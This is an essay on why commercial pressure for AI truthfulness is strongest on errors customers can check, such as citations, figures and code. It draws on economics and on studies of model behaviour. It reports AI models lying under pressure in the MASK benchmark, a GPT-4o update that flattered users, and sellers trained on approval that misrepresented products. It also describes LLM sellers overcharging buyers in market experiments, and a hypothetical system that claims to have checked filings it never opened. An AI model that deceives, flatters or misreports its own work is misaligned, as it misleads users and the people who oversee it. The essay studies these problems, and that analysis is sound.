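# Why market pressure for AI truthfulness concentrates on errors customers can verify

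## The argument and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to these models. People use them to answer questions, write software, summarise documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The models also make false statements. A reader can spot some within a minute, such as a reference to a book that does not exist, but others may go unnoticed in a document for years.

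Competition gives the sellers a reason to reduce falsehoods, since a customer who catches one may take their business elsewhere. There is an argument that this reason is much stronger for some statements than for others:

1. Customers punish the errors they detect. They complain, cancel, switch to a rival or sue.
2. Whether customers detect an error depends on the checking cost: the time, money and expertise it takes to find out whether a statement is true.
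3. Several kinds of AI statement cost customers too much to check. Among them are a model's account of its own work or reasoning, its forecasts, and advice that leans towards someone's interest.
4. Developers train their models on what customers and graders punish, a grader being a person or program that scores a model's answers during training.

Commercial pressure for truth is therefore weak on the statements in premise 3, unless honesty about checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones. This is plausible, since Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), working with models that lie in test settings, got some of their best results by training on generic examples of honest behaviour.

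The conclusion is only that lost sales will not force a developer to train its models for honesty about things nobody can check. It does not imply that models usually mislead people about such things, because a developer may train for honesty out of conviction, for safety or for fear of regulators.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, contains an early version of the argument. It raises the hope that customers will want truthful AI and that companies will compete to supply it, but gives several reasons for doubt. Customers who cannot detect a falsehood cannot easily pay to avoid it. Research on truthful systems benefits every company, including those that did not fund it, and part of the gain from truthful AI goes to society at large. The paper also questions premise 1, because customers may not care strongly about truthfulness until society expects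 it. It draws an analogy to corruption, which persists and varies widely between countries even though customers would presumably prefer honest firms. That analogy fits hidden errors better than visible ones, because customers rarely see a bribe but do see a spreadsheet fail.

Economists have a standard reply to worries of this kind. If firms can prove their quality, the best firm will do so. Buyers will then think worse of the firms that stay silent, which gives the next best firm a reason to prove its quality too, and so on until nearly all have disclosed. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) compares this reasoning, due to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, with the market for AI and concludes that where products are close substitutes, developers can gain more usage from flattery and outward signs of trustworthiness than from disclosure that buyers can verify. The standard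 reply depends on buyers being able to check the proof, so it is weakest where checking is hardest.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Accuracy is how often a system's statements are true. A model that answers 100 questions about capital cities and gets 97 right is 97% accurate on those questions.

An AI system is honest when it states what it represents as true, even if that is wrong. Suppose a model's training text ends in March and a company replaces its chief executive in April. If the model names the old chief executive in June, its statement is honest but false.

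Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a forecasting system gives an 80% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on 160 of them, its 80% forecasts are calibrated. A system can be accurate but badly calibrated, for instance when it gives 99% confidence for a set of answers and 90% of them are right.

A statement can also be true and misleading. "Revenue grew 40% last year" may be correct for a company that bought a large competitor while its own sales fell. Writers disagree about whether to call this dishonest. *Truthful AI* mostly uses a narrow standard, which judges a system on whether it states falsehoods and not on how the listener reacts, because a broader standard is too vague to enforce. Anthropic's document on the character it wants for its Claude models counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception if they create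 a false impression. The forum essay *Truthfulness standards and credibility* describes a known gap in the narrow standard, which may protect a user manipulated by an explicit falsehood but not one manipulated by a story. Much of the advice in premise 3 falls into that gap. It is called shaded judgment here, meaning advice tilted to flatter the user or serve someone's interest without any plainly false statement.

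Honesty is harder to measure than accuracy because a tester must find out what the model represents as true as well as what it states. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,500 factual propositions. For each, they first gave the model a prompt with a reason to state something false, such as a request for a press statement on a subject where the truth would be embarrassing. They then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a lie if the model's answer to the first prompt conflicted with that belief. None of the models they reported on was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, and lying rates ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

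Those rates describe models of early 2025 under prompts that the testers wrote to draw out lies, so they are no guide to ordinary use today. More important for the argument, accuracy across 27 models rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A customer who sees fewer wrong facts with each new model therefore learns little about the models' honesty.

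### Four senses of "uncheckable"

For market purposes, a claim is checkable when the customer can find out whether it is true soon enough to act on the answer, and when checking is worth the time and money. A claim can fail this test in four ways, which call for different remedies.

Some claims are impossible to check with present methods. Claims about what a model "really" cared about when it made a decision come close, because there may be no record that settles them.

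Some claims can be checked only by someone other than the customer. A patient cannot tell whether a chatbot has read her scan properly, but a radiologist can. Economists call goods like this credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them. The customer lacks the access or expertise to check the claim, and a third party might solve that problem.

Customers can check for some errors only later. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. By then the customer has already followed the diet, and the company may have replaced the model that recommended it.

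Finally, some claims cannot be settled by a single case, however long the customer waits. A coin landing heads once doesn't show whether it is fair. Similarly, if an AI favours a sponsor's products, each recommendation may be defensible, and the bias shows only when someone compares hundreds of them.

None of these limits is fixed. The same essay points out that preparation can make checking easy. With an answer key or a good set of test cases, anyone can grade a solution in seconds. Its main claim, the "verifier's law" of the title, is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks for training have answers everyone agrees on, and a program can grade many of them quickly and with little error. If that is right, the effort of checking affects both whether customers complain and what developers choose to train.

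Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow. They argue that the first AI products to sell widely were those whose output people could verify in seconds: chat, images and short pieces of code. Cheaper computation keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and expertise, which do not get cheaper in the same way. They therefore predict that as AI systems take on longer tasks, firms will find it profitable to use output that nobody has verified. The argument is theoretical, and early adoption also has a simpler explanation, since early models could do only short tasks. The forecast about long tasks does not depend on why the early products sold.

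### How developers train a language model

Premise 4 is a claim about training, which has three main stages.

The developer begins with text prediction, or pretraining. The model receives a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

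$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for everything before it. Truth does not appear in the formula. A misconception that many people have written down is, for this purpose, good text to predict. Pretraining leaves a model with wide knowledge and no settled habit of answering questions, so the developer next trains it on examples of good answers.

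The next stage of training uses human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to push the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward therefore depends on what the raters noticed and liked. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

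Customers can take the place of raters, and OpenAI has described the result in one case. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. This is good evidence that developers train on customers' reactions and that customers do not reliably punish flattery. But flattery this blatant was noticed, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

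The third stage uses tasks that a program can grade. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts this method with human ratings. A fixed rule, rather than a reward model, compares the model's output with a reference answer. The method suits mathematics, where there is a known result, and software, where the program can run tests. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports that for reasoning and work over many steps, developers often skip the human-ratings stage and go straight to graded tasks.

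Automatic grading rewards accuracy on whatever the program grades, but a crude grading rule can still reward a bluff, which is a claim the model makes without grounds because it earns reward unchecked. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam. If a right answer scores one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score nothing, then a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The paper proposes changing the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on.

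Premise 4 needs one qualification, because a developer can penalize errors that no customer would catch, as long as some grader can catch them. OpenAI, for example, lists correctness, safety and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour among the things it rewards, along with users' approval. Developers can often check answers better than their customers can, because they can keep records of what the model did, set questions whose answers they know, and run the same prompt a thousand times. But customers give them little reason to spend money on these checks when customers cannot see the result.

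### One memo, seven statements

Suppose an analyst at an investment fund asks an AI system whether the fund should buy shares in a listed freight company. The system reads documents, builds a spreadsheet and returns a memo. The memo cites an article on freight prices, gives the company's revenue for last year and includes a formula that projects its cash flow. It also includes the statements "I checked all twelve filings" (three years of quarterly reports) and "I weighed cost most heavily". It gives a 70% chance that the company's profit margin will rise next year, and it recommends buying. The costs in its table are rough estimates.

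| Statement | Who could check it | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The analyst | At once | A minute to find the article, perhaps half an hour to see whether it supports the point |
| Revenue figure | The analyst | At once | Minutes, with the annual report |
| Spreadsheet formula | The analyst, or a colleague good with spreadsheets | At once | Minutes to an hour, with test numbers |
| "I checked all twelve filings" | Whoever holds a log of the system's actions | At once | Low with the log, high without it |
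| "I weighed cost most heavily" | Nobody directly; a researcher could gather indirect evidence | After many repeat runs | High |
| 70% forecast | Anyone who keeps a record of many forecasts | A year for this one, longer for a record | Low for each forecast, high for the whole record |
| Recommendation to buy | Someone who can compare many memos and their results | Years | High |

The analyst cannot check the sentence about the filings, though someone else easily could. She could read all twelve filings herself, but that would take the hours she meant to save, and it would test the memo's contents without showing which filings the system had opened. A log would show which ones it had opened, but not whether it had used them.

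There is no record against which to check an AI system's statement "I weighed cost most heavily." A researcher could change the share price in the source documents, run the task again many times and see how often the recommendation changed. If it never changed, the statement would look doubtful. If it sometimes changed, the researcher would know that cost can influence the system's recommendations, but not that cost mattered most in this one.

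The forecast's outcome will be known in a year, but it will barely test the forecast, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Suppose that events to which the system gives a 70% chance actually happen 60% of the time. Even over 100 such forecasts, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about five percentage points in either direction, so a ten-point error is only just distinguishable from chance.

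The fund will act on the recommendation, which has most of these difficulties. The result arrives years later, it is hard to separate from the general rise or fall of the market, and nobody learns how the money would have done elsewhere. If the system favors "buy" because the analyst seemed to hope for that answer, or because of a commercial arrangement she does not know about, the bias will show only across many memos, which she does not have.

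A fake citation, a wrong revenue figure or a broken formula, however, gives her something definite to send to the company that sold her the system. If she checks all three and finds them right, she will probably trust the memo's other four statements more. That is reasonable only if whatever made the first three right also applies to the other four, and training a system against an answer key can make its revenue figures correct without changing how it describes its own work.

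## Economic models and market experiments on goods buyers cannot judge

Economists studied buyers like the fund's analyst long before anyone sold AI. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the fit of a coat, which a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience qualities, such as the taste of a wine, which a buyer can judge after using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which ordinary use never reveals. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so she cannot tell from the result whether she needed the operation.

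Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) argue in *AI as a Credence Good*, which has not been peer reviewed, that AI services fit none of these classes neatly. A user can see the price, speed and interface immediately, but reliability often stays hidden, because someone can act on an answer and still not know whether it was right or whether a much better one was possible. The analyst's memo has qualities of all three classes. She knew its price before ordering it, she will notice a broken formula when she uses it, and she may never notice a bias in the recommendation.

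### What a falsehood costs the seller

When is the fear of losing customers enough to keep a seller honest? Let g be what the seller gains from a falsehood, d the chance that the customer detects it, and L the profit the seller loses if she does. The falsehood brings in g for certain and costs d × L on average, so honesty pays when

$$d \times L > g$$

Suppose g is $2, which might be a sponsor's fee or the money the developer saves by not training the falsehood out of the model. Suppose also that losing a customer costs the developer ten months of profit at $5 a month, so L is $50. Honesty is then more profitable if d is above 2/50, or 4%.

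Perhaps one customer in four looks up a citation, so the expected loss from a fake one is $12.50, and a seller who thinks ahead will get rid of fake citations. If a recommendation favors a sponsor, perhaps one customer in 500 finds out. The expected loss is then ten cents, and L would have to exceed $1,000 before honesty paid. These detection rates are invented, but they could be much closer together and still fall on opposite sides of the 4% break-even rate.

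The condition does not include the customer's loss. A biased recommendation may cost her far more than a fake citation would, but the seller still loses only $50, and only if she finds out.

Both d and L can vary widely with circumstances. An AI system gives similar answers to millions of people, so one customer who catches a falsehood can warn the others. L then includes their business too, and a tiny d may be enough. That is roughly what happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. But a warning spreads only if a single case is convincing, and one slightly generous review of a sponsor's product doesn't prove the point the way a fake citation does. Auditors could raise d for statements like those in the review by sampling many answers at random, without any effort from customers.

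Competition can lower L. If it reduces the monthly profit per customer from $5 to $1, L falls from $50 to $10 and the threshold for d rises from 4% to 20%. L also falls if customers believe every rival has the same fault, since they then have no reason to leave.

Reputation can even do harm. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, describe an earlier model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki in which some sellers are dishonest and always recommend the serious treatment. Honest sellers who don't want to look dishonest then have a reason to recommend it too rarely, and trade that would have benefited both sides can disappear. The same problem might arise if an AI adviser avoided recommending a sponsor's product even when that product was the best.

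### Two tasks, one of them checked

The reputation condition treats each falsehood separately, but a developer has one staff and one budget, so how it handles checkable claims may affect how it handles the others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this kind of problem in 1991, using the case of an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure.

In a simple version for AI, the developer puts effort t₁ into the truth of checkable claims and effort t₂ into honesty about uncheckable ones. The two efforts together cost

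$$C(t_1,t_2)=\tfrac12 t_1^2+\tfrac12 t_2^2+k\,t_1 t_2$$

where k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. If k is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper, for instance because a single training method improves both.

Customers pay the developer a for each unit of t₁. They pay nothing for t₂, which they cannot see, but the developer has a fixed motive m for it, which might be conviction or worry about regulators. It chooses the efforts that make a·t₁ + m·t₂ − C as large as possible. At that point one more unit of either effort costs exactly what it brings in:

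$$t_1 + k\,t_2 = a, \qquad t_2 + k\,t_1 = m$$

The first equation gives t₁ = a − k·t₂. Putting this into the second gives

$$t_2=\frac{m-ka}{1-k^2}$$

The table shows what happens with m = 0.5 when customers become stricter about checkable claims and a rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

| k | Effort on checked claims (t₁) | Effort on unchecked claims (t₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.73 | 0.33 → 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
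| −0.5 | 1.00 → 1.40 | 1.00 → 1.20 |

When k = 0.5, stricter customers reduce effort on unchecked honesty by more than half, and that effort falls to zero at a = 1. The same customers increase it when k = −0.5, so the dispute is entirely about the sign of k.

A developer that cares more about honesty (a higher m) starts from a higher t₂, but each increase in a changes t₂ by the same amount whatever m is. If k is negative, even a developer with no such motive (m = 0) supplies some unchecked honesty as a by-product. For example, t₂ is 0.53 when a = 0.8 and k = −0.5.

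Holmström and Milgrom advised employers to weaken the reward for measured tasks when these compete with other tasks for a worker's effort, for example by paying a flat wage. That remedy isn't available here, because nobody can expect customers to stop caring about broken code.

For AI, k combines two effects. The tasks probably compete for the company's budget, and training that rewards a model for true checkable claims could make its other statements either more or less truthful.

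### Evidence from factories and nursing homes

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories. Workers offered a bonus for each piece they made produced more, but the quality fell, as the model predicts for a positive k.

Nursing homes are a closer comparison, since families choosing one can see little of the care. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative, a United States government programme, required homes to publish scores on some measures of quality but not others. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that the published measures improved after the programme began and the unpublished ones got worse. Families' choices came to depend on the published scores, which gave homes a commercial reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they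 devoted to quality, which suggests that they shifted effort from unpublished measures to published ones.

Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes responded just as strongly as commercial ones, improving on what they had to disclose and getting worse on the rest. Inspectors also cited the nonprofits for fewer deficiencies. A higher m would produce this pattern of better initial care and the same decline in undisclosed quality once publication starts.

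Two other studies of the industry examine the checks themselves. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that homes improved strongly on several core dimensions in response to a central inspection, but nearly all of the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The ratings were still somewhat useful for predicting which homes were better than others. *Under pressure* (2019) examines homes that report on themselves and calls false reporting a strong possibility, though it has no direct evidence of it. When a score depends on what sellers report about themselves, pressure to raise it may change their reports without improving quality.

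The factory and nursing home results are good evidence that k is positive for a company's budget, but weak evidence about what training does to a model. A nurse who spends an hour on a published measure cannot spend that hour on an unpublished one, and a company's budget is limited in the same way. But a model that has learned to admit ignorance about capital cities uses up nothing by also admitting ignorance about its own work.

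### A laboratory market for expert services

Researchers can observe cheating directly in a laboratory, where they know what each buyer needed. In the standard experiment, four sellers face four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem. A cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. The buyer earns 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it fails, and pays the seller's price either way. A buyer who stays out of the market earns 1.6.

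Sellers can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (overtreatment), or charging for the expensive treatment while giving the cheap one (overcharging). An AI system that opens three of twelve filings and reports that it checked them all is doing something close to overcharging.

If sellers care only about money and no rules bind them, they will always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so a buyer who foresees this expects a payoff of 5 minus the price and enters only if the price is 3 or less. The market then produces 12 per round out of a possible 24.

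In theory, two rules fix this. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment she received, so the seller must charge the price for that one. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one then earns 1 on each, so he has no reason to choose the wrong one. Buyers can work this out from the prices, so they go to that seller.

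Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested these predictions with 936 participants. They varied liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation (whether buyers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds). Liability had a crucial effect, and verifiability at best a minor one. Reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and maximised trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

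*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reprints some of the 2011 figures, all from markets with competition but no liability. Efficiency is the share of possible gains that the market achieved, measured relative to everyone staying out.

| Rule | Buyers who entered | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
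| Verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Verifiability had a larger effect in these four markets than the summary of the whole experiment suggests. Even with both rules in place, though, sellers gave over a third of the buyers with a big problem a treatment that could not work.

In this market, a buyer who pays and earns nothing knows that the seller undertreated them. Sellers still risk undertreating buyers who can recognise them because it saves 4 each time. At the average price of 5.80 in the market with reputation alone, an honest seller earns only about 1.80 a visit, since the right treatment costs 4 on average. The seller therefore has to lose more than two later visits before cheating becomes unprofitable, and a buyer with four sellers to choose from might not have come back anyway. So the reputation condition can fail even when d is close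 to 100%, because L is small. Premise 1 therefore holds only if customers are worth keeping and notice when they are cheated.

Liability's success in the laboratory also may not carry over to real markets. In the experiments, sellers under liability could not choose a treatment that failed. In a real market, the victim has to prove what the seller did, and Erlei and Meub point out that proving fraud or negligence is often impossible. A legal duty to act in the client's interest, such as a trustee's, is hard to enforce for the same reason when the advice is only slightly biased.

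### Language models as sellers and buyers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) replaced human sellers with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, instructed to earn as much as possible for the person they represented. The buyers were Americans recruited online, and each market lasted one round. Without rules, between 44% and 50% of buyers entered the market when the sellers were AI, compared with 66% when the sellers were people. With liability, 77% or 78% entered with either kind of seller.

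The buyers were right to be cautious, because without rules the model gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Among human sellers, only 15 to 20% overcharged, although nobody would have found out who they were. Roughly 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four buyers.

One result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers can infer honesty from a seller's incentives. Erlei gave one version of the model 300 decisions from the human market as examples. Under verifiability, it priced the treatments at 4 and 8, earning 2 on either. About two-thirds of buyers chose it, the same share as chose human sellers. The model gave all of them the cheap treatment, although it would have earned just as much by giving each buyer the right one. Equal margins are a good sign in a human seller, because most people are honest when it costs them nothing, but here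 buyers could not use them to predict what the seller would do.

Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, for both buyers and sellers, and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each condition. Sellers given no aim, or told to maximise their own payoff, undertreated almost every buyer with a big problem. Buyers stayed away at first, but sellers cut their prices, and nearly all the buyers had entered by about the fourth round. The buyers responded to prices but largely ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

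Letting buyers recognise sellers had no consistent effect on buyers' earnings. When sellers had no stated aim, buyers as a group earned $184 over the 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers and $103 if sellers were anonymous. When sellers were instructed to be selfish, buyers earned $55 with recognition and $160 without it. They would have made $102 by staying out of the market.

Instructions changed behaviour far more than market rules did. Sellers told to care about fairness, or about the total payoff, undertreated at most 12.5% of the buyers with big problems under any condition. Without verifiability, those told to care about the total payoff also lost money, because they set prices too low to cover their costs. In one setting, with verifiability and anonymous sellers, sellers told to care about fairness earned 0.85 a round, while selfish ones earned 0.54. Treating buyers decently can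 therefore be profitable in some markets, though here it came from an instruction that buyers could not see.

### Training on simulated customers

The sellers in those experiments followed instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained sellers on customers' choices, the step premise 4 describes. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. Simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with 20 different personalities, read two pitches for a product and picked one. The researchers then trained the seller on the winning pitches. A second method also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked new pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation.

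A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the sellers had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

Training on winning pitches alone produced the 6.3, a gain of about six percentage points over an even split against the untrained Llama model. The 14.0% comes from the other method, which gained 5.9 points. It is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was the same before and after training. The whole difference came from the third run, in which the untrained model's rate was unusually low. Under the first method, the Qwen model's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its sales barely moved,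 so the false claims do not seem to have sold the products.

Other parts of the study are stronger. With a second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and education instead of by life story, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training had a higher rate than every run before it. On a social media task, the rate of invented facts in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, although Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Together, the results support the claim that training on approval can make a model less truthful, but they do not show that it reliably does.

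The simulated customers saw only the two pitches. They could not look up the product, return it or leave a bad review. The experiment is therefore a fair test of training on approval when nobody checks, but it does not test whether checking would have stopped the deception. A real buyer of the watch case would learn what it was made of when the parcel arrived. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches, and nothing else, to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted.

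Simulated buyers have also responded to market rules differently from people. Verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% in the human markets, but lowered it from 47% to 9% in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets where the sellers had no stated aim. Using AI buyers to predict the rule's effect on people would therefore have given the wrong direction. El and Zou note that this objection to simulated buyers is weaker where the customers are AI agents shopping on someone's behalf, since a simulated AI buyer is then a copy of the real one.

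### Would wary buyers force sellers to prove their honesty?

Grossman and Milgrom argue that buyers' suspicion of silence pushes firms to disclose, even if buyers cannot detect errors themselves. This can protect AI customers only if a seller can prove that its model is honest, and if customers understand the proof and are suspicious enough of sellers that don't offer one.

Erlei ran a further experiment to test whether buyers are suspicious enough. Human sellers could let Claude make their decisions, with instructions to maximise the seller's payoff. When this instruction was hidden, 70% of buyers entered the market, compared with 56% when they could see it. Seeing it would have made no difference if buyers had already assumed that the AI served only the seller, so many buyers gave an unknown AI seller the benefit of the doubt.

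In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company can build a more reliable AI system, which is slower and costs more to run, and can pay for a truthful certificate that only some users understand. Suppose the extra reliability is worth $10 to each user, the delay costs them $2 and the system costs $3 more to run. The better system is then worth $5 per user to society, before the cost of building it. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user values the better system at 0.3 × $10 − $2 = $1 more than its rival, which doesn't cover the extra $3. In this example, more than half of users must understand the certificate before the better system can be profitable. The model leaves out the suspicion that Grossman and Milgrom rely on, because users who can't understand a certificate ignore it. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, in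 which voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers do not understand it.

Even successful disclosure may not leave customers better off. Hu and Lei model a single seller who faces a known chance of being monitored. When that chance is high enough, the seller arranges a test that fully reveals what the client needs, but also raises prices until the client gains nothing from the service.

Proof is the hardest of the three. Before he recruited human buyers, Erlei ran simulated markets with Claude on both sides. The AI buyers assumed the worst, and without liability none of them entered in any of the 40 markets he ran under each set of conditions. Some sellers were instructed to be fair or to maximise the total payoff, and they would have treated buyers honestly even without rules. They could not show this, so buyers avoided them too. When sellers cannot prove anything, buyers' suspicion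 shuts the market down without bringing out any information.

The argument worked well where proof was possible. In another version of the experiment with human sellers, each seller who used Claude chose the model's aim, and some groups of buyers saw the choice. Without any market rules, 80% of buyers entered when they could see the aims and 66% when they could not. Showing the aims cut the share of buyers who went to a selfish AI seller from 53% to 11%, and raised the share who went to one that maximised the total payoff from 20% to 58%. Efficiency, the share of the greatest possible total income, was 74% when the aims were visible and 52% when they were hidden.

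Buyers could believe what they saw because the experimenter vouched for it. A developer that announces its model favours nobody's products has no one to vouch for it, and customers can't tell its announcement from an identical one by a competitor whose model does favour some products. The developer may not want anyone to vouch for its model either. In Erlei's markets without rules, sellers earned the most when the AI was selfish and buyers did not know it, averaging 1.9 each, compared with 1.1 when buyers knew.

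## Errors customers catch in citations, figures and code

Premise 1, that customers punish the errors they detect, should hold best where the mistake is plain and the customer is paying for expertise. The philosopher Dan Williams made the optimistic case in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", a March 2026 essay mainly about politics. He thinks social media moved influence away from experts and that language models are moving it back. He coined the word "technocratising" for the language models' effect (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026).

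Williams's reasoning, quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), is partly commercial. He argues that AI companies hope to make huge profits by putting expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands, and that a system full of partisan or false content would work against that goal. He adds that companies face reputational and legal risks if their systems produce "dangerous or demonstrably false information".

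The word "demonstrably" limits the second reason, because a company risks little from a falsehood that nobody can demonstrate. The first reason is limited too, because customers can pay extra for accuracy only if they can tell which system is more accurate. Williams's case is therefore strongest for business customers who use an answer right away and find out if it fails. AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*, an unsigned summary of the essay, reports that he concedes models invent facts and flatter users. He claims only that they are better than the realistic alternative, social media feeds.

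An opinion piece in the Miami Herald reaches the opposite conclusion by considering chatbots that depend on engagement and advertising, which gives the companies running them a reason to have them say whatever keeps people coming back. Both accounts could be right, because a bank that pays for correct figures is a different customer from someone chatting for free.

### What developers and testers report

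Companies advertise accuracy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model was "significantly less likely to hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods, than its predecessors. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, say the improvement is largest when the model reasons before answering, and that hallucinations still occur. OpenAI presumably advertised fewer errors because it believes buyers care about them, which supports premise 1. The announcement is weaker evidence about the errors themselves, since OpenAI did the measuring. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, adds that performance remained uneven across tasks.

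*Public Media vs. P(dystopia)* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes tests, presented by Katherine Maher, the head of the American broadcaster NPR, in which public broadcasters asked commercial AI systems about the news. In those tests, 45% of the answers had significant problems, usually missing or misleading attribution, and 20% contained outdated information or a significant invented detail. Publishers have a stake in attribution, so the 45% may overstate how many answers would bother an ordinary reader. The 20% is harder to dismiss, because news is among the easier things to check and customers would probably complain about errors at that rate.

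Zuckerman also explains why customers' complaints might not be enough to make AI news summaries accurate. Readers who accept an AI summary don't visit the news site behind it, so the site earns less from advertising, and publishers are putting up paywalls and other barriers to keep AI companies from using their work. A developer under strong pressure to get the news right may then have less good reporting to draw on. AI can't be the main cause of the publishers' financial trouble, since the 80% fall in advertising revenue that Zuckerman cites happened over twenty years, but it could make the shortage of good reporting worse.

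None of these figures shows customers leaving over errors. The broadcasters' results could mean that customers don't notice mistakes, that they notice but stay, or that developers are trying to reduce errors and have not yet succeeded.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the last of these, and they trace the first cause to pretraining. To write only true sentences, a model must in effect sort true sentences from false ones. It can learn grammar because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears only once in the training text, the model has little to separate it from other possible dates, so it will make mistakes even if every sentence it learned from was true.

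Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. In a similar test, they told an open-source model to answer only if it knew, and it still gave wrong dates on three attempts. This suggests that customers can easily check an answer by asking the same question several times. If the answers differ, they can't all be right, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

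Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers compete on tests that give no credit for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that grade this way, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software.

To see what a penalty would change, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose chance of being right is p expects to earn

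$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

from answering. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If c is 0, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If c is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if c is 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

In a hypothetical test of two models on 100 questions, one answers them all and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other, more cautious model declines 35 and gets 58 right and 7 wrong.

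| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Confidence needed to answer | Bold model's score | Careful model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
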